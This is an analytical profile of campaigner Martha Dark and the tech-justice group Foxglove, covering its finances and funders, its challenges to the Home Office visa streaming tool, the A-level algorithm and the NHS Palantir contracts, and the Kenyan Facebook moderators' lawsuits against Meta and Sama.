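# Martha Dark: from human rights operations to co-founding and running Foxglove

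## Dark's career and the growth of Foxglove

Martha Dark is a British campaigner who co-founded Foxglove, a non-profit registered in London, and now runs it with the solicitor Rosa Curling. Foxglove brings lawsuits and public campaigns against governments and large technology companies. It first became widely known in the summer of 2020, when ministers abandoned two algorithms that it had challenged in legal cases. One sorted visa applications, and the other set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most English university places. Since then Foxglove has supported Facebook's content moderators, who review posts and remove those that break the platform's rules, and has gone to court over a data centre in Buckinghamshire. In *Who We Are*, Foxglove describes its aim as tech justice, by which it means that companies and states should stop abusing technology and everyone should get a fair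 share of its benefits.

Dark came to the field as a manager, while her co-founders, Curling and the American lawyer Cori Crider, came from casework. The press rarely covers budgets and staff handbooks, so annual reports and the company register are better sources on the first half of her career.

### Reprieve and Open Rights Group

Dark's earliest recorded post in the field is head of operations at Reprieve, a human rights charity. In *Interview with Maya Foa (Reprieve)* (2023), Foa, its joint executive director, told Lissa Harris that Reprieve works in two areas, stopping executions around the world and opposing abuses that governments commit in the name of the war on terror. Reprieve says its investigators, lawyers and campaigners depend on "a small operations team to run the organisation". The dates of Dark's time there are not on the public record, but the recorded order of her jobs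 puts it before March 2018.

That month she moved to Open Rights Group, a campaigning body founded in 2005 to defend privacy and free speech online. Its board had decided the previous December to appoint a chief operating officer to help Jim Killock, the executive director, lead the organisation, and it appointed Dark on 23 March, according to Open Rights Group's *Report and Accounts 31 October 2018* (2020). The group had nine staff and an income of £476,000. It listed only Killock and Dark as executive staff, and both reported to the board at its quarterly meetings.

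During that financial year the group wrote a reserves policy, a staff handbook and a policy on finance and expenses. Its directors credited nobody in particular, though organisations hire a chief operating officer to do this kind of work. The group also ended the year with a surplus of £24,532, after a deficit of £36,893 the year before, and its reserves nearly doubled to £52,000. Dark can take only some of the credit for that, because she arrived almost five months into the year and the extra money came mostly from grants, which rose from £105,820 to £190,803. The directors wrote in Open Rights Group's *Report and Accounts 31 October 2019* (2020) that they had again improved their administration and financial systems "significantly". That report's company page no longer lists executive staff, and the public record gives no date for Dark's departure.

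Open Rights Group also used the courts. In the month of Dark's appointment, it was preparing to challenge the "immigration exemption", a clause in new data protection law that let the government deny people rights over their own data where those rights might hinder immigration control. It sought a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. The group and its partner the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, raised £40,300 from the public and began the case in August 2018. Their law firm, Leigh Day, had announced in March that Rosa Curling was their solicitor. Dark was therefore helping to manage one of Curling's clients, which was bringing a crowdfunded case about the state's use of data, much like Foxglove's early cases against the government.

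### Founding Foxglove

Dark had met Crider at Reprieve. Crider has a Harvard law degree and spent twelve years at the charity, where, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*, she led a team representing Guantánamo detainees and survivors of drone strikes. The drone cases led her to focus on technology. While interviewing bereaved families in Yemen in 2014, she realised that American officials often did not know whom they were killing and had chosen their targets based on phone activity. She left Reprieve in 2018, after winning an apology from the British government for a Libyan family whom the UK had helped to kidnap.

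Dark and Crider began discussing a new organisation in January 2019 and set it up five months later, as Crider recalled in Welcome to the Jungle's *This is how power is now exercised* (2020). Their reasons overlapped but were not identical. Dark told Novara Media in late 2020 that they saw the unchecked power of the big platforms as "the biggest next threat to society, social justice, and democracy". Crider spoke more of her impatience with digital ethics conferences, where she had listened to executives and thought that "someone just needs to sue these people".

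Crider is the best source on what Dark brought to Foxglove. She said that she would never have started it without Dark, whom she called "a kind of machine of energy and efficiency". Co-founders are generous in interviews, so her description of how they worked together is more useful than the praise. She said that she saw problems and Dark responded with the twenty things they now had to do about them. Crider also brought long experience of investigation and the press, and Curling brought a practice in English public law, which people use to challenge government decisions.

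The founders incorporated the company on 14 June 2019. Companies House's *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company* lists all three as directors from that day. Curling left the board on 19 July and returned on 3 March 2021. She was still a solicitor at Leigh Day in October 2019, when the firm quoted her on the immigration exemption case, and in August 2020, when it named her as the lawyer for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a student challenging the A-level algorithm. Foxglove was supporting the same challenge, according to a notice republished in Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams*, so Curling was working with Foxglove while at Leigh Day.

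This probably explains why descriptions of the founding differ. Novara Media credited only Crider and Dark, while *Foxglove Legal*, a profile by Foxglove's funder the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, names all three, as does Foxglove itself. Three people joined on the first day, and two of them ran Foxglove for most of the next two years. In August 2020, days after the protests over A-level grades, Foxglove told its new Twitter followers that it had two staff.

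Foxglove is a community interest company (CIC), limited by guarantee and without share capital, according to Endole's commercial company profile, *Foxglove Legal Community Interest Company*. A CIC is a British company form for organisations that must serve a community purpose, and one without shares has no shareholders to pay. Novara Media also called Foxglove a law firm, which is an understandable mistake. Foxglove is not a charity either. It paid £37,626 in corporation tax on its surplus for 2022–23, and its salaried executives can sit on its board.

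Foxglove does strategic litigation, which means bringing a case to change a rule or practice for many people as well as to help the claimant. Judicial review suited a tiny organisation because it was useful even before a judgment. Crider told Novara Media that the government felt able to ignore freedom of information requests, whereas a judicial review obliges it to disclose evidence and justify its decision. Dark gave a similar account in *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, published in 2022 by the European AI Fund, one of Foxglove's funders. She said many of the early cases began as attempts to find out how a system worked, because "we can't challenge what we can't see". In her view the law has a role, but curbing the technology giants also needs political action and a mass movement, which is why Foxglove pairs its cases with public campaigns.

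The programme was broad for two people. Response-ability.tech's *Martha Dark*, a conference biography from the first year, lists three lines of work: government decisions shaped by unfair technology, exports of harmful technology from Europe to poorer countries, and abuses of power by big tech companies. The work on exports was slow to develop, and Novara Media still described it as a hope at the end of 2020. Support for tech workers grew instead. Dark said in 2022 that all three founders had believed from the start that stronger workers would be "a major strategic check" on the platforms.

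### Dark's post and the change of leadership

Companies House still lists Dark's occupation as chief operating officer, the title she held at Open Rights Group, but her role is now broader. *Martha Dark, Director*, her official Foxglove biography, says that she directs the organisation's campaigns and daily operations, looks after infrastructure and resources, and supports casework and investigations. She also approves the annual accounts on the board's behalf.

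Dark and Curling share responsibility for strategy and management as co-Executive Directors, but Curling oversees the legal side. *Head of Legal*, a 2025 Foxglove job advertisement, states that the successful candidate will report to her. Dark has also become one of the organisation's public voices. In posts from autumn 2025, Dark (2025) shared coverage of her appearance at the Labour Party conference, where she spoke about the energy and water that data centres use. In the same posts, she advertised for a head of operations to lead on finance, personnel and compliance, a role similar to her own earlier work at Reprieve and Open Rights Group.

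Part of the widening resulted from Crider's departure. Foxglove announced that she would step back as a director in September 2024, after five years co-directing the legal work and leading communications. She moved to two policy institutes, Open Markets and the Future of Tech Institute, to work on monopoly power. The register dates her resignation to 13 September, while Foxglove's accounts date it to 31 August. Dark and Curling continued as co-Executive Directors and began looking for an advocacy director.

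Alix Dunn joined as a non-executive director on 8 September to help with governance and strategy, a change that drew less notice than the other one that month but may matter as much. Every earlier director on the register is a founder, so Foxglove had no outsider on its board for its first five years. The people who ran the organisation also supervised it and approved its budget, and in 2023–24 the directors' pay totalled £246,685. At Open Rights Group, where Dark had worked before, a separate board oversaw the executives, and by 2019 the group's own community had elected most of that board. Dunn's appointment moves Foxglove a step closer to that arrangement, although the two executives still outnumber her.

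In April 2026, Dark's biography also listed her on the boards of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, and Fair Trials International, a criminal justice charity. The EDRi listing was out of date. She joined that board in May 2020, according to EDRi's *Board* page as it stood in July 2022, and members may serve two three-year terms, so she could have stayed until May 2026 at the latest. But two later versions of the page do not list her. The older one still includes Thomas Lohninger, a member since 2019 whose six years would have run out in 2025, so Dark had left by then. The newer one, which shows a different president, also omits her.

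The Fair Trials entry looks out of date as well. *Trustees Fair Trials International*, a list published by the regulator, the Charity Commission, showed five trustees in January 2026, and Dark was not among them. It also marked the charity as in administration, a form of insolvency. Charities update these lists themselves, so this one may have been out of date, but Dark had probably already left. Neither organisation's page gives a leaving date.

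### Income, staff and funders

Foxglove's income grew more than eightfold in its first five years. The figures below come from its *Report and Accounts 30 June 2021* and *Report and Accounts 30 June 2024*, each of which also covers the previous year. The first period began when the company was incorporated in June 2019.

| Year to 30 June | Income | Average staff | Grants, share of income | Public donations, share of income |
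|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £152,751 | 2 | 97% | under 3% |
| 2021 | £466,017 | 4 | 82% | 18% |
| 2023 | £1,212,319 | 9 | 85% | 5.4% |
| 2024 | £1,286,684 | 7 | 88% | 4.5% |

The table omits 2021–22, which also ended in surplus, with reserves rising from £84,547 to £142,033. By June 2024 they had reached £304,628. The directors had set a target in 2021 of three months' operating costs, and the 2024 reserves were within a few days' costs of it. Foxglove's financial management reflects Dark's background. Its reserves policy, expenses policy and quarterly financial reporting resemble those in Open Rights Group's report for 2018, and it uses the same small accountancy firm, Urban Ledgers.

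That firm prepared the accounts from the directors' own records but did not audit them. In Foxglove's *Accountants' Report* (2024), on the year to June 2023, it wrote that it had "not carried out an audit or any other review" and expressed no opinion on the figures. The report on the following year repeats the wording. This is lawful because British company law exempts small companies from audit, and Open Rights Group relied on the same exemption. But Foxglove's income had by then passed £1 million, above which an English charity would have needed an audit.

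Public donations peaked as a share of Foxglove's income in 2020–21, at 18 per cent. That financial year began just before the A-level protests, when Foxglove was briefly famous, and the attention probably explains the peak, though the directors did not offer an explanation. The share later fell partly because grants grew, but donations also fell in cash terms, from £84,846 in 2020–21 to £58,273 three years later.

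Foxglove's own operations stopped growing in 2023–24, the last year in the table, although its income rose. Its staff shrank, and its spending excluding payments to partner organisations was almost unchanged, at about £1.04 million compared with £1.03 million the year before. Those payments rose from £2,995 to £220,850.

Most of Foxglove's money comes from a few large donors. In 2023–24 three bodies within the Open Society Foundations, the network founded by the financier George Soros, provided £269,001, of which £65,679 was payment for contract work. The Ford Foundation, whose grants have included money for work with tech workers, gave £201,220. The Sigrid Rausing Trust gave £150,000 and the Oak Foundation £100,000. Together these four sources supplied 56 per cent of Foxglove's income. Three years earlier the largest donor was Luminate, set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife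 Pam, which gave £92,765.

Foxglove calls itself "an independent non-profit organisation" on its page on the petition site 38 Degrees. Its lists of funders for 2020–21 and 2023–24 contain no government department or technology company, so the bodies it sues do not fund it, which is the independence a litigant most needs. It is less independent of foundations. Because it draws 88 per cent of its income from them, or 93 per cent with the contract work, it has to choose projects that some foundation wants to fund, even if no donor ever interferes in a case. Open Rights Group shows that a different mix is possible at a smaller scale, since its supporters gave 48 per cent of its income in 2018.

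Foxglove addresses its dependence on donors through disclosure. On its *Funding* page it promises to be transparent about its money, says that it relies on donations from hundreds of individuals, and undertakes to publish details of all major donations. It keeps the last promise in its accounts, which list every foundation with an amount. The page itself names five funders but omits Ford, Sigrid Rausing and Oak, three of the four largest in 2023–24, so readers have to open the accounts to find them. In August 2026 the newest accounts on the page were those for 2023–24. Individuals' gifts would have covered less than three weeks of that year's spending. Disclosure is valuable because it lets outsiders look for a donor's influence, but it does not reduce Foxglove's dependence on its donors.

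The terms of Foxglove's grants are more reassuring than the share of its income they make up. Unrestricted grants, which Foxglove can spend as it likes rather than on a purpose agreed with the funder, made up a third of its grant money in its first year and 59 per cent in 2023–24. Donors also pay much of the funding in advance. At the end of June 2024 Foxglove held £1,653,505 for later work, more than it had spent in the previous year. Losing a single big funder would hurt, but Dark and Curling would probably have a year or more to replace it.

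## Challenges to government algorithms and NHS data contracts

Foxglove's first case concerned a computer system that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. Dark told Response-ability.tech in 2020 that Foxglove had learnt of it from a 2019 Financial Times article, and that its investigations often started with something in the news. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report to Parliament by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, had already described the system, so Dark's later statement that nobody knew it existed until 2019 is not quite right. But the report's pages on the system do not mention nationality, which became the central issue in the case.

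### The visa streaming tool

The Home Office introduced its "streaming tool" in 2015 to sort visa applications by risk. An applicant filled in an online form, then handed over documents and biometric data at a visa centre. Staff at a decision-making centre entered the application into the tool, which ran through a series of yes/no questions and rated it green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An official then decided whether to grant the visa. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on known immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of earlier visas.

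The rating affected how long that official could spend on the application. The table gives Bolt's figures for visit visa decisions made at the Croydon centre in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Decisions expected per officer per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 25 |

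An officer who met these targets had about six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one. Amber and red applications also needed extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, so granting a red application meant more work and more questions for the officer than refusing it.

Nationality affected the rating in two ways, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The tool automatically gave a red rating to applicants whose nationality was on a Home Office list of those it considered risky. For everyone else, nationality could still contribute to an amber or red rating in combination with other answers. The Home Office admitted in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was "one of the relevant factors", but never disclosed how much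 weight each factor carried.

The list could also reinforce itself. A nationality could be added after a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. Applicants from listed countries received red ratings, and officials refused red-rated applications more often. Those refusals then became evidence for keeping the country on the list, so a country could in principle have stayed on it even if its citizens had stopped overstaying.

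Officials refused red applications about fourteen times as often as green ones. A tool that worked well would also have put the weakest applications in the red group, so the gap does not prove that the ratings swayed officials. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rating and neglect evidence against it. He wrote of "a risk" that the tool would become "a de facto decision-making tool", and he worried most about officials approving green applications too readily. UK Human Rights Blog overstates this by reporting that he found it had already happened. The critics get more support from a less famous passage in his report, where he described managers who appeared to defend particular decisions by pointing to the rating when inspectors disputed them.

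### The claim and the Home Office's answer

Foxglove supported the claimant, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), an immigration charity. Rosa Curling and colleagues at Leigh Day acted as solicitors and instructed three barristers. The Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which finances digital rights cases in Europe, gave Foxglove an emergency grant for the first legal letter and later a full grant. Dark organised Foxglove's crowdfunding page, *Deported by algorithm*. ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims* attributes the page's text to her, including its description of the tool as a "digital hostile environment". The phrase refers to Theresa May's policy of making Britain inhospitable to people without secure immigration status.

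JCWI filed the claim in June 2020. It mainly argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, which the Equality Act 2010 defines to include nationality. The Home Office relied on an exception in the Act that lets a minister authorise officials to examine applicants of some nationalities more rigorously. JCWI replied that the authorisation covered only closer scrutiny, whereas the ratings in practice influenced who got a visa. It also argued that the tool was irrational, a separate ground of judicial review, because it rated people as high risk based partly on its own earlier ratings. Foxglove added that the Home Office had not carried out the data protection assessment that such a system required.

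A year earlier, the Home Office immigration minister, Caroline Nokes (2019), had told the Commons that the tool was "effectively, an automated flowchart" with no machine learning in it. She said that it allocated applications to officials, who judged each one on its merits, and that they had granted over 51 per cent of those singled out for further scrutiny. Bolt's table shows officials refusing 51 per cent of red visit applications, so she seems to have reversed the figure, but a grant rate of nearly half still supports her claim that a red rating did not settle the outcome. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* reports that, at a later inspection, inspectors were confident that officials did not automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officials considered green ones individually, since Croydon was by then granting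 99.5 per cent of them.

No judge heard these arguments. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign, and it did so four days later. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the Home Secretary also undertook to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, and to disclose the assessments. But Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) quotes the department's statement that it did "not accept the allegations".

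The replacement at first ignored nationality. Staff checked each applicant against four criteria, including recent travel and whether they could afford the trip on their income, and treated anyone who met three as a routine case. But *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) found that in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination under a ministerial authorisation. At the end of 2022, the Home Office was using 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, to send applications to more senior officials. Each profile combined nationality with other criteria.

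Neal, Bolt's successor as chief inspector, thought the new system appeared to comply with equality law. Each profile had an equality assessment, though some were long overdue for review. Managers acknowledged that the lawsuit had made them rethink their approach. The case therefore made the Home Office more careful about how it used nationality but did not end the practice. Refusals under two immigration rules still count towards a country's place on the list, so the loop that JCWI challenged may continue in a narrower form.

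### Dark's argument about secrecy and power

Dark argues from this case that governments use algorithms to decide who gets a visa, a university place or a benefit, and that the people affected cannot contest a system that officials hide from them. She told Response-ability.tech that algorithms "reflect the preferences of the people who build them and use them". In her view, the visa tool reinforced and accelerated existing bias at the Home Office rather than creating it. She wants public bodies to publish what data their systems use, how the systems work and how officials check them for bias.

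The usual objection to disclosure is that applicants who know the criteria can tailor their answers to them. The Home Office still withholds parts of its visa guidance on grounds of national or border security, and it refused Foxglove's early questions under an immigration exemption in freedom of information law. Its own inspectorate, ICIBI, thought it could reveal much more. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* recommended that it publish an explanation of the tool in as much detail as possible and without jargon. Dark's argument needs qualifying, because secrecy made the challenge to the visa tool slow and expensive but did not prevent it. Foxglove and JCWI brought the challenge without ever seeing the tool's full workings, and the legal correspondence helped bring the role of nationality to light.

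Dark also thinks that experts alone should not settle these matters, and she has asked officials to consult the communities a system will affect while it is still in development. In its introduction to an interview with her, the European AI Fund credits Foxglove with opposing the "myth" that only programmers and data scientists should have a say in AI. Dark welcomed the Cabinet Office's algorithmic transparency standard, a format for public bodies to describe the systems they use. The standard was still voluntary in 2022, and she said Foxglove was encouraging councils to pilot it.

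Dark called it "brilliant" that governments should look for efficiency through algorithms, and gave the example of farmers who use AI to choose better crops. She worries that the benefits are unfairly shared, and that governments, companies or individuals can use technology to gather wealth and power at everyone else's expense. Her argument is more political than technical, so she could still object to a perfectly accurate system if it made a powerful institution harder to hold to account.

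### Exam grades and benefit fraud

The A-level dispute ended much faster. Ministers had cancelled the 2020 exams because of the pandemic, and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades, partly according to each school's past results. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, a student supported by Foxglove, threatened a judicial review. Ministers dropped the algorithm four days after results day and gave pupils their teachers' grades instead. In an article for the funder Luminate, Dark wrote that Foxglove and Parfitt-Ford "put a stop to" the algorithm. The threat of a case added legal pressure, but pupils were also protesting and the Scottish government had already abandoned a similar system, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

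Foxglove's challenge over benefits has moved much more slowly. It supported the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People in challenging an algorithm used by the Department for Work and Pensions. Dark says the department uses it to pick people for fraud investigations, and that it disproportionately singles out disabled people. She described claimants living in "fear of the brown envelope", the letter that opens an investigation and can mean months of hardship. The department repeatedly refused to explain how the system worked, so outsiders could not easily test the allegation of bias. In 2022, and again in the Luminate article (2023 at the latest), Dark said the challenge was continuing. She reported no ruling or concession, and the status of the challenge in 2026 is unclear.

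### NHS contracts and Palantir

Dark was most directly involved in these disputes at the start of the pandemic. In late March 2020 the government announced a Covid-19 datastore, a pool of health data for policymakers, and named Amazon, Microsoft, Google, the British AI firm Faculty and the American data company Palantir as partners. Within days Dark sent a freedom of information request about the deals. When the government did not answer, Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy threatened to sue, and the government emailed them the contracts just before they were due to file. About 15,000 people had backed a campaign for the contracts' release.

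The contracts showed that the terms had changed after Foxglove's first demands. Some companies had originally been given intellectual property rights and permission to train their models on the data, but the new terms removed both. The timing suggests that the demands had an effect, though officials may have had other reasons. A second lawsuit, over a £23 million deal with Palantir, ended in 2021 when the government conceded. Dark says the government also had to agree to consult the public before extending the data deals beyond the pandemic. She credits a coalition of doctors, pensioners, journalists and politicians with pausing a separate plan to pool patients' records nationally.

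NHS England still chose Palantir in 2023 to run the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across NHS trusts, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. Campaigners then focused on a break clause in early 2027. In a 2026 open letter, *New Health Secretary Yvette Cooper*, Foxglove objected to Palantir's work for the American and Israeli security forces and argued that many hospitals found the software of little use. In June 2026 it also published research reporting that a third of trusts using the platform's tools were performing fewer operations than before. This comparison cannot show that the software caused the fall, but it weakens the case that the platform was increasing operations everywhere.

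By then the campaign extended well beyond Foxglove. The British Medical Association had told doctors to limit their use of the platform, and two parliamentary committees called for the contract to end. Good Law Project, which also campaigns through the courts, ran its own campaign against Palantir.

On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would continue until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027, and that Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Palantir welcomed the decision, and Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated it. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) gave Foxglove's more guarded view that ministers had offered only "words". Hegarty also claimed that without Foxglove and its partners, ministers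 would have approved the extension months earlier. This is plausible, since the government had held a full review under political pressure, but nobody can check it.

The review had reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, replied that the contract already required the company to provide up to 24 months of support after termination. If so, ministers could have ended the deal without a sudden gap in service. Dark had warned in 2020 that companies which "bed in with the NHS" would be much harder to remove after the pandemic. Frith accepted part of her point when he told MPs that the NHS must avoid "over-dependence" and should not tie itself to a single technology. Hegarty and other colleagues ran the 2026 campaign with Dark, and Hegarty made the public statements on the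 November decision.

### The claim that Foxglove had "yet to lose"

In the Luminate article, Dark wrote that Foxglove had "yet to lose" when it took the government to court over an algorithm that discriminated. Her statement is consistent with the known outcomes, but it covers very few cases, and none of the victories over government that she lists came from a judgment. The Home Office withdrew the visa tool after JCWI had filed its claim, ministers dropped the A-level algorithm after a threat of legal action, and the benefits challenge was unfinished. The disputes over NHS contracts, which her statement does not cover, also ended in disclosure or concession.

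Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the visa case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. JCWI's Chai Patel said the withdrawal "effectively concedes the claim", according to EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The claimants got most of what they had asked for, since the Home Office stopped using the tool. They had also asked the court to declare the tool unlawful, but it did not.

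A High Court judgment binds the parties, and lower courts must follow its reasoning in later cases. EIN reported that JCWI itself planned to rely on an earlier judgment, a 2004 House of Lords ruling that British immigration officers at Prague Airport had discriminated against Roma travellers. A withdrawal creates no such precedent. A settlement or formal undertaking can hold a department to particular promises, but it does not establish what the law requires of other departments. Withdrawal also spares both sides the risk of a bad precedent, so a department with a weak case has a good reason to give way early.

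openDemocracy and Foxglove lost little by never reaching court, because they wanted the Covid-19 contracts and the government could not make these secret again after handing them over. The visa case left more unresolved, because no court decided how far a nationality rating may influence an official before it goes beyond what the minister authorised. Even if JCWI had won, the ruling might not have banned nationality lists, since the Equality Act allows ministers to authorise them. But it could have set limits on the list that the Home Office introduced the following year.

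## Support for Facebook content moderators

Dark says Foxglove began working with Facebook moderators in 2019, its first year. Meta, which owns Facebook, has fought claims by its Kenyan content moderators since 2022, and by late 2026 the claims had not gone to trial. In the visa and A-level disputes, by contrast, ministers gave way soon after a legal claim or the threat of one.

### The work and its harms

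In The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*, Nathan Nkunzimana, a former moderator in Nairobi, described watching horrors for eight hours a day while some colleagues screamed or cried. A former university teacher interviewed in Hellerstein's (2023) *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* came across his friends' faces a few weeks into the job. Moderators at first had 70 seconds to assess each item and later only 50, according to Odongo's (2026) *The human cost of keeping social media clean*.

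The Nairobi moderators reviewed Facebook content for Sama, a Californian outsourcing company. Meta announced the Nairobi centre with Sama in 2019. Sama signed the moderators' employment contracts and accepts that it was their employer, but they worked in Facebook's own software. Much of the later litigation is about which company owed them a duty of care.

*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes court papers in which moderators say they were paid about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues in other countries were paid $18 to $20. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had defended local pay levels, arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". Living costs explain part of the pay gap, but they are a weak justification for limited medical cover. The moderators say their cover was worth around 50,000 shillings, less than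 $400, and did not include dedicated psychiatrists. Meta, Sama and Sama's successor as contractor, Majorel, deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health at work.

Confidentiality agreements made the harm to moderators harder to treat. Dark told the European AI Fund in 2022 that the agreements are meant to stop moderators from talking about the work, even to their families. Odongo adds that some felt unable to tell a therapist what had caused their symptoms. The secrecy also hampers Foxglove, which relies on workers coming forward.

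The most detailed medical evidence comes from Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he examined 140 former moderators about a year after they stopped the work and gave his opinion in an affidavit. Odongo reports that 81 per cent of those assessed had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and that at least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause.

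Those are very high rates, but they come from people who were suing over the harm. Neither report mentions a comparison group or any assessment of the moderators before they started. The moderators had also lost their jobs, and the migrants among them risked having to leave Kenya, which could have made their symptoms worse. So the evidence that many were ill is stronger than the evidence on how much of their illness came from moderation. Sama did offer departing staff a year of support, which suggests it knew the work could do lasting damage.

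### The open letter and the Irish hearing

Much of Foxglove's early work for moderators concerned Ireland. In 2020 more than 200 moderators from several countries signed an open letter to Facebook's leaders (Response-ability.tech, 2020). Moderators at the company's Dublin office had to come in during a strict pandemic lockdown that October. In November Leo Varadkar, then Ireland's deputy prime minister, promised to press Facebook about their conditions.

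Dark later credited Foxglove with "orchestrating" the world's first parliamentary hearing into Facebook moderators' working conditions, which took place in Ireland. The word slightly overstates Foxglove's role, since a parliament decides whom to hear, but a hearing suited workers whose contracts discouraged them from speaking. Foxglove says on Coworker, a petition site for workers, that it helped over 360 Facebook workers speak out in its first two years. Publicity and political attention could embarrass Facebook, but the moderators needed a court to order it to pay anyone or provide a psychiatrist.

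### Daniel Motaung's case

Daniel Motaung came from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama in Nairobi. His lawyers say that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with PTSD and severe depression. He led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to MediaWell's summary of a TIME magazine investigation, and Sama dismissed him the same year. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

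Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022. Mercy Mutemi's firm, Nzili and Sumbi Advocates, represented him. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* sets out his claims, including forced labour, union-busting and breaches of his constitutional rights to dignity, privacy and fair pay. He also alleges human trafficking, arguing that Sama brought disadvantaged people to Nairobi under false pretences. He wants compensation for current and former moderators, the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, protection for unions and an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

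In her interview with the European AI Fund that week, Dark said the filing was her proudest achievement. She chose it over the government cases Foxglove had already won, although the new case had only just begun.

Meta asked the court to remove it from the case. A later appeal judgment, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), sets out both sides' arguments. Meta said it was an American and Irish business that did not trade in Kenya and had never employed Motaung, so Kenya's constitution did not bind it. Mutemi replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users, earned revenue from them and paid the country's digital service tax. She also argued that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work remains liable when that work injures someone.

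On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. Motaung had not obtained the permission he needed to serve court papers abroad. Gakeri did not want a procedural fault to defeat the claim, so he gave Motaung a chance to correct this, and granted the permission almost a year later, in January 2024. Press reports and campaigners took the 2023 ruling to mean that Meta could be sued in Kenya, but the passages that the appeal judges quoted are narrower.

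### The dismissed moderators' case

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and issued redundancy notices to its moderators in Nairobi. In March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the Luxembourg company that was taking over the contract. Others joined them, and most accounts now put the group at between 183 and 187. The moderators say that the redundancies were a sham, meant to punish them for Motaung's case, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

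Sama responded that it had held several consultation meetings and that it didn't need criteria for choosing whom to lay off because it was abolishing every moderation post. Meta said it had no say in another company's redundancies, and Majorel said that it alone chose its recruits.

The moderators won the early rulings. Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi blocked the dismissals on 20 March 2023, before hearing from the companies. A month later he rejected Meta's objection to the court's jurisdiction and extended the order. Foxglove announced in *Facebook loses the argument (again)* (2023) that the moderators would keep receiving pay "for now". On 2 June another judge, Byram Ongaya, found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer. He extended their contracts until the end of the case and ordered Meta and Sama to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care. He also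 barred Meta from giving the work to new recruits at Majorel unless it kept the existing moderators on.

The orders were hard to enforce. Both sides agreed to mediation in August, but eNCA's *Sacked Kenya moderators say mediation with Meta collapses* reported in October that it had failed, and Mutemi accused the companies of buying time. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) reports that Nderi refused because he did not think Meta had breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously".

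On 20 September 2024 three appeal judges gave two judgments, one against Meta and one in its favour. In the first, they dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction in both cases. They held that only a full hearing could settle the disputed facts of whether Meta did business in Kenya and whether it had employed the moderators. In the second, reported by Kenya Law as *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), they set aside all of Ongaya's orders because he had decided contested facts before any trial. They noted the companies' complaint that the moderators had produced only one medical report, on a case of insomnia. Kanyanya's evidence, by contrast, covers 140 people.

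The first judgment was a win for the moderators because it kept Meta in both cases, and Foxglove headlined its announcement "Big win in Kenya!" But on the same day the moderators lost the orders on contracts and psychiatric care, and the judges left open whether Meta is liable under Kenyan law. Even a careful 2026 overview by Toussaint Nothias of New York University mentions only the ruling that kept Meta in the cases.

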